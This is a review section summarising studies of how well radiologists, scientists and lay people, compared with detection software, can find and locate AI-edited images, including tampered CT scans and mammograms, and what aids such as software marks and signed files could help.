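### Drawing boxes around AI edits

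More recent experiments have asked people to draw a box around an AI-edited region. The usual score is again the area where the marked and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Approximate answers score low under this measure. For example, a box centred on the edit but twice its width and height scores only 0.25, even though it contains the whole edit. The score is also not corrected for chance, so a box around the entire image scores 0.25 if the edit covers a quarter of it.

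In *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark*, Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025) showed 1,000 images, half of them unaltered, to 42 people in batches of 20, with three to five people judging each image. They had used GPT-4o to sort the edits by deceptiveness. The most deceptive were those that GPT-4o classified as realistic and then could not reliably distinguish from the original. The table compares people's results with the overlap scores of the localisation model TruFor, before and after retraining on the researchers' inpainted images.

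| Edits | People who detected the edit | Overlap, people | Overlap, TruFor | Overlap, TruFor retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 35% | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Intermediate | 60% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Not deceptive | 74% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.89 |

People located the altered region better than TruFor and three other models, before retraining, on the least deceptive edits, but worse than all four on the most deceptive. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored people against boxes made from the true masks, while the models mark individual pixels. After retraining, TruFor did far better than people in every group.

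The boxes people drew overlapped little with deceptive edits, seemingly more because people missed the edits than because they marked the wrong place. If undetected edits were scored as zero overlap, the average overlap on detected edits was about 0.54 for the least deceptive group and 0.37 for the deceptive group, a drop of about a third. The detection rate fell by more than half between the same two groups.

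*From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* describes a smaller test with newer editing tools, in which ten people judged images drawn from a set of 500 real and 500 edited ones. They flagged 55.5% of the edited images. The boxes they drew to mark the edits had an average overlap of 0.107 with the altered pixels and contained 17.4% of them. The paper's best model had an overlap of 0.193, but on the full benchmark, which contained many more images.

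Two features of the test made a low score likely. The researchers had already removed edits that reviewers found unrealistic, and they scored the boxes against a map of individual changed pixels, so even a perfectly placed box would contain many unchanged pixels. One of the reported figures must be wrong. The reported precision of 22.2% means that fewer than a quarter of the flagged images were edited. With 500 edited images and a hit rate of 55.5%, participants would have had to flag about 1,250 images for that precision, but there were only 1,000.

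Algorithms are also worse at locating plausible edits. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* replaced the same object in each photograph twice, once plausibly and once implausibly, with the same editing tool and settings. It tested nine localisation models on three collections of photographs, and average overlap with the edited region was lower for the plausible edits in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The difference was usually small. One model, ObjectFormer, scored 0.186 on plausible edits and 0.221 on implausible ones in a collection of everyday scenes.

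The drop for people in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study was much larger, from 0.40 to 0.13. This may be partly because their groups contained different photographs, which the researchers had sorted by how deceptive they looked. Still, both results suggest that an edit chosen to suit the scene is harder for a reviewer to locate, and often somewhat harder for the software that might help them.

### No localisation tests with adversarial noise

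The alterations in these studies replaced, removed, added or retouched something in the scene. None was adversarial noise, an adversarial patch or an image-scaling attack. In the experiments on human perception of adversarial noise, participants had other tasks, such as judging which of two images looked adversarial or which label a machine had given.

The results on edited objects may not carry over to noise. Noise changes the texture of one area but leaves the objects the same, so plausibility has no obvious equivalent. A viewer would have to notice the disturbance itself, so its strength and the texture around it would probably matter more than whether the scene makes sense. People who can see a patch of noise could presumably point to it, but these experiments did not measure how often people would find a faint patch in a single image, after correction for chance.

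## Expert reviewers, rare targets and marked-up images

Professional reviewers might do better than the students and online volunteers in most of these experiments. Radiologists, whose job is to find small abnormalities in images, are the best-studied example.

### Lung scans with cancers added or removed

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adds cancers to three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs or removes them. The software cuts a small block out of the scan, fills its centre with generated tissue and pastes the block back. A scan can contain more than 157 million three-dimensional pixels, and the generator fills a cube only 16 pixels wide.

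Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans. The researchers did not mention tampering before the first 80 scans. Of these, 30 had added cancers, 30 had cancers removed and 20 were untouched. The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to pick out added, removed and genuine nodules in the other 20.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
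|---|---|---|
| Patients with an added cancer diagnosed with cancer | 99% | 60% |
| Patients with a removed cancer called healthy | 94% | 87% |

The radiologists were otherwise accurate. In the first trial they found cancer in 29 of 30 readings of patients who really had it, and never reported it in healthy patients. The 94% may be slightly too high, since the paper's patient-by-patient results give 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. The figures after the warning come from only 15 readings of each kind. The paper also gives them as 70% and 90%, apparently because it counts a diagnostic AI as a fourth reader.

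The warning helped much more with added cancers than with removed ones. A suspicious radiologist can examine an added nodule closely, but a removal leaves ordinary-looking tissue that could be anywhere in the lungs. The radiologists reported a removal in only 2 of 30 judgements of sites where a cancer had been removed, compared with 5 of 23 judgements of sites where nothing had been removed, so they showed no ability to locate removals.

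A crude edit of similar size was easy to detect. In a separate test, the radiologist with five years of experience examined ten scans into which software had pasted a real tumour without matching it to its surroundings. The radiologist recognised all ten as fake but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong noise texture.

### Training on altered mammograms

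Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, asked five breast-imaging radiologists to judge whether mammograms were real. A generator had added signs of cancer to some mammograms and removed them from others. It redraws the whole image, so the radiologists could also notice unintended changes elsewhere.

The radiologists first judged 436 images, half of them fake. They then studied 100 real mammograms, each beside its fake version and an image of the difference between the two. Nobody explained what to look for. Finally, they judged 440 new images, again half fake.

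| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes caught, before | Fakes caught, after | Real images recognised, before | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Average accuracy was 64.2% before training and 63.6% after. Only reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught more fakes but also labelled more real images as fake, so this reader could simply have become more willing to answer "fake". Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced readers recognise fakes with little or no loss in recognising real images, but readers 1 and 4 caught about as many fakes as before, and reader 1 recognised fewer real images.

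More time did not compensate for this. Readers 2 and 5 took the longest in both tests and had the lowest accuracy.

Training may work better when it covers specific flaws. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) classified the visible flaws in AI-generated faces and used the list to teach people to recognise them. Their accuracy improved, and lessons about one generator's flaws worked better than general lessons. However, reviewers often don't know which generator an attacker used, and the study used fake faces rather than small edits to real photographs.

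### Reader studies from 2026

The closest recent study to CT-GAN is *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, by Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026). They used inpainting to erase lesions from several kinds of medical image. For a control version of each image, they instead inpainted a region of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who knew that the study concerned automatic edits, read 212 images and said whether each was edited. On images from their own specialties, their AUROCs were 0.64 and 0.68, respectively. Two trainee physicians in an earlier round scored 0.54 and 0.55. A classifier trained to find such edits reached 0.826 on the control edits, so the images contained evidence that the readers mostly missed. The specialists' results are interim because more radiologists are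 still reading the images.

The erasures were less medically convincing than those in CT-GAN. The specialists said the lesion was still present in 16 of 36 images edited with the main tool, perhaps because traces of it remained. A specialist can therefore reach the right diagnosis without noticing the edit.

*LesionStudio* (2026) tested the opposite change, inserting artificial lesions into emission tomography scans. One physician found 26 of the 30 inserted lesions but could not distinguish them from real ones (AUROC 0.49).

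Scientists did no better with figures from their own field. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, used an image generator to reverse the apparent results in 52 published figures of either tumours or western blots, which display proteins as dark bands. Twenty-four researchers with doctorates flagged 38.5% of the altered figures and 38.5% of the authentic ones, a d-prime of 0. The test was hard because Luo and colleagues had discarded failed forgeries, as an actual forger would.

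Radiologists are better at recognising synthetic images generated from scratch than those based on a real image. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to judge 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones. Half of the synthetic images were generated from a text description alone. For the other half, the generator also received a real, normal X-ray and added signs of disease. This resembles a local edit, although the generator redraws the whole image. The radiologists identified 56.1% of the text-only images but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, and wrongly flagged 7.6% of real X-rays as synthetic.

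Two other studies used fully generated X-rays. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the radiology society RSNA, describes a test of 17 radiologists. Only 41% noticed AI-generated images without prompting, and accuracy averaged 75% once they knew some were present. In *GazeVaLM* (2026), 16 radiologists averaged 80% accuracy on chest X-rays.

The table puts these results in order. Chance is 50% or 0.5 in every row.

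| Study | Readers | What was fake | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LesionStudio* | 1 physician | Inserted lesions | AUROC 0.49 |
| Luo and colleagues | 24 researchers | Results shown in figures | Balanced accuracy 50% |
| Gurram and colleagues | 2 trainees | A filled-in region | AUROC 0.54 and 0.55 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 radiologists | Whole film, based on a real one | Balanced accuracy 63% |
| Gurram and colleagues | 2 specialists | A filled-in region | AUROC 0.64 and 0.68 |
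| Wang and colleagues | 4 radiologists | Whole film, from text | Balanced accuracy 74% |
| RSNA | 17 radiologists | Whole film | Accuracy 75% |
| *GazeVaLM* | 16 radiologists | Whole film | Accuracy 80% |

Experts seem to do worse when more of the image is taken from a real one. The two results from Wang and colleagues are the best evidence for this, because the same people judged both kinds of film. The other rows differ in too many ways for us to attribute the gap to the size of the altered region.

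The study that RSNA describes found no correlation between radiologists' years of practice and their accuracy. Medical expertise probably helps a reader notice implausible anatomy, but a good local edit leaves most of the anatomy intact.

### When altered images are rare

In each of these tests where the mix of images is known, at least half were altered or generated. The share is far lower in most real collections, which causes two problems.

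The first is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade report, specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work but 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common in the set. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

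The second problem is arithmetic and would remain even if reviewers stayed equally alert. If a share $\pi$ of images is altered, the number of clean images flagged for each altered image found is

$$\frac{F(1-\pi)}{H\pi},$$

where $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. Suppose one image in 1,000 is altered and a reviewer has the rates that Kelly measured for image-scaling attacks, 57.3% and 37.1%. In a million images, the reviewer finds 573 of the 1,000 altered ones and wrongly flags about 370,600 clean ones, or about 650 for each altered image found. An image that the reviewer flags has a 0.15% chance of being altered, compared with 0.1% for an image picked at random.

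The same calculation for other reviewers and detectors gives these numbers:

| Reviewer or detector | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Clean images flagged per altered image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, image-scaling attacks | 57.3% | 37.1% | 647 |
| Radiologists, synthetic chest X-rays | 45.0% | 7.6% | 168 |
| B-Free, inpainting with background restored | 65% | 2.7% | 42 |
| Peak spectrum, local image-scaling attacks | 81% | 1% | 12 |

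The rows in the table involve different attacks, so they can't be used to compare people with machines on one task. They still show that the false-positive rate matters more than the hit rate when attacks are rare. Doubling the hit rate can at most halve the false alarms per attack found, but the false-positive rates in the table differ by a factor of 37.

Reviewers who rarely find an altered image would probably flag fewer images. With the same d-prime of about 0.51 but a false-positive rate of 1%, the reviewer in the example would find only 3.5% of the altered images and would still raise about 290 false alarms for each one found.

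Other working conditions affect detection. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva found that people detected fewer deepfake videos when fakes were rare, the viewing time was short, the video quality was low or something else competed for their attention.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises an attempt that tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was adding periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports success with a similar method, mixing known targets into the work and telling people afterwards whether they found them. The benefit for each kind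 of target depended on how often that kind appeared among the known targets, so practice on inpainted objects might not help a reviewer find adversarial patches.

Inattention may also cause people to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Some misses in laboratory experiments are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance, so a reviewer who can return to an image may miss fewer targets than these experiments suggest.

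### Showing reviewers where to look

An obvious remedy is to have software mark the suspicious region. The best-known experiments used video. In *Deepfake Caricatures* (2022), Fosco, Josephs and colleagues trained a network to find the flaws in a fake video, then exaggerated them so that a viewer could see the distortion. *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (2023), by Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, reports that this made people better at detecting fakes and more confident in the decisions they made with the model's help.

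Greater confidence is useful only when the software is right. If the software exaggerated harmless details in a genuine video, the viewer would see a distortion it had created. A heat map or written warning at least leaves the picture unchanged, so the reviewer can check it.

An algorithm's prediction can also help reviewers when it doesn't mark a location, and it can help most when the algorithm and the reviewer make different mistakes. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) describes an earlier deepfake experiment in which people and an algorithm were about equally accurate but made mistakes on different features. People who saw the algorithm's prediction did better than those who did not.

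Some evidence on still images comes from medicine. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026), four radiologists viewed synthetic breast scans with maps showing where the generator was uncertain. The maps gave useful guidance in 49% of evaluations and raised the radiologists' confidence in 32% of cases. These figures don't measure the radiologists' accuracy, and the task was not to find tampering. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given reviewers marked-up versions of locally edited photographs and compared the effects of correct and incorrect marks.

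Research on visual search gives a rough idea of how accurate the marks would have to be. When Zhang and Geisler marked the only place where a target could appear, average d-prime rose from 1.22 to 2.17. With a threshold that treats both kinds of error equally, these values correspond to accuracies of about 73% and 86%. Suppose software marks one place in every image, and the reviewer looks only there. If the mark is on the altered region in a share $q$ of altered images, the reviewer's balanced accuracy is

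$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.86q + 0.14(1-q) + 0.86\right] = 0.5 + 0.36q.$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the hit rates with a right mark and a wrong one, and the third is the share of untouched images that the reviewer passes. This reviewer matches someone with no aid only when the mark is right in about 63% of altered images. If it is right in only 30%, accuracy falls from 73% to 61%. A reviewer who also searched the rest of the picture would lose less from wrong marks. The example assumes that marks help as much in photographs as they did in patches of visual noise, which nobody has shown.

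A detector's ability to provide such marks depends on the edit. On inpainted images with restored backgrounds, the two commercial services caught only 10–12% of edits. If one image in 1,000 is altered, an image that such a service does not flag still has about a 0.09% chance of being altered, down from 0.1%. A reviewer who assumes that unflagged images are unaltered would do worse than one who had no aid.

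Localisation models such as TruFor are a better basis for an aid on these images, though not on images with redrawn backgrounds. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test, TruFor marked the most deceptive edits more accurately than people did, so its maps could help with the edits people are worst at finding, provided that it rarely marks anything in untouched photographs.

Reviewers could also help detection software by selecting the area it examines. A network that Nebioglu and colleagues trained did much better on crops of the edited region than on whole images, so examining only the selected area could avoid much of the dilution. This would work only for edits that the reviewer already suspected.

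Another aid, which needs no detector, is to show reviewers an image one segment at a time. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* found that people searched more accurately this way. It cites estimates that 24–36% of missed targets in mammography occur because the radiologist never searched the area containing them. Because this method shows every segment, it cannot direct a reviewer to the wrong place, but it doesn't help someone who looks at an edit and sees nothing wrong, as many of Deng's participants did.

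### Originals and signed records

Detection is much easier with an exact copy of the original because software can subtract one image from the other, provided both files have gone through the same compression and resizing. Comparing them by eye is less reliable, as shown when people failed to find Dutta and Zhang's blended patches.

Seeing a genuine image can help reviewers spot a fake, even when the two show different patients. Wang and colleagues took the synthetic X-rays, each based on a real film, that each radiologist had failed to spot, and showed each one beside a real X-ray of the same disease from another patient. The radiologists then identified 79% of the fakes from one generator and 84% from the other, when guessing would give 50%.

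Part of that gain comes from having to choose, which makes radiologists act on suspicions too weak to report. Under the simple signal detection model, their earlier hit and false-positive rates predict about 66% correct on these missed images even if the comparison itself doesn't help. The remaining 13 to 18 points may come from seeing a genuine film for reference.

Reviewers often have no original to compare with, but a signed record can still show whether a file has changed. The scanner or camera calculates a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. An intact file does not fail by chance, so the check avoids the false alarms that overwhelm human reviewers.

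A failed signature check does not show where the file changed or whether the change was harmful, and ordinary resizing or compression also makes the check fail. A valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. It would not expose an image that an attacker altered before signing it, such as a poisoned picture released as training data.

Adoption is a larger problem. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues noted that the standard file format for medical scans already allowed signatures, but they had not seen a hospital imaging system use them. Digital watermarks, which are hidden signals that tampering damages, can also show where an image changed, but they add noise that might interfere with diagnosis. Wang and colleagues and the radiologists behind the study RSNA describes still recommended signatures and watermarks in 2026. Until most genuine files have signatures,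 a missing one is only weak evidence that an image is not authentic.

Journal editors can ask for original images without new equipment. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require uncropped raw images and check their metadata, and that peer reviewers look for biological inconsistencies rather than digital flaws. These measures would make it harder to falsify a figure, but an author who can falsify the published figure may also be able to falsify the raw image. A digital signature created by the camera when it takes the picture would make a falsified raw image easier to detect.
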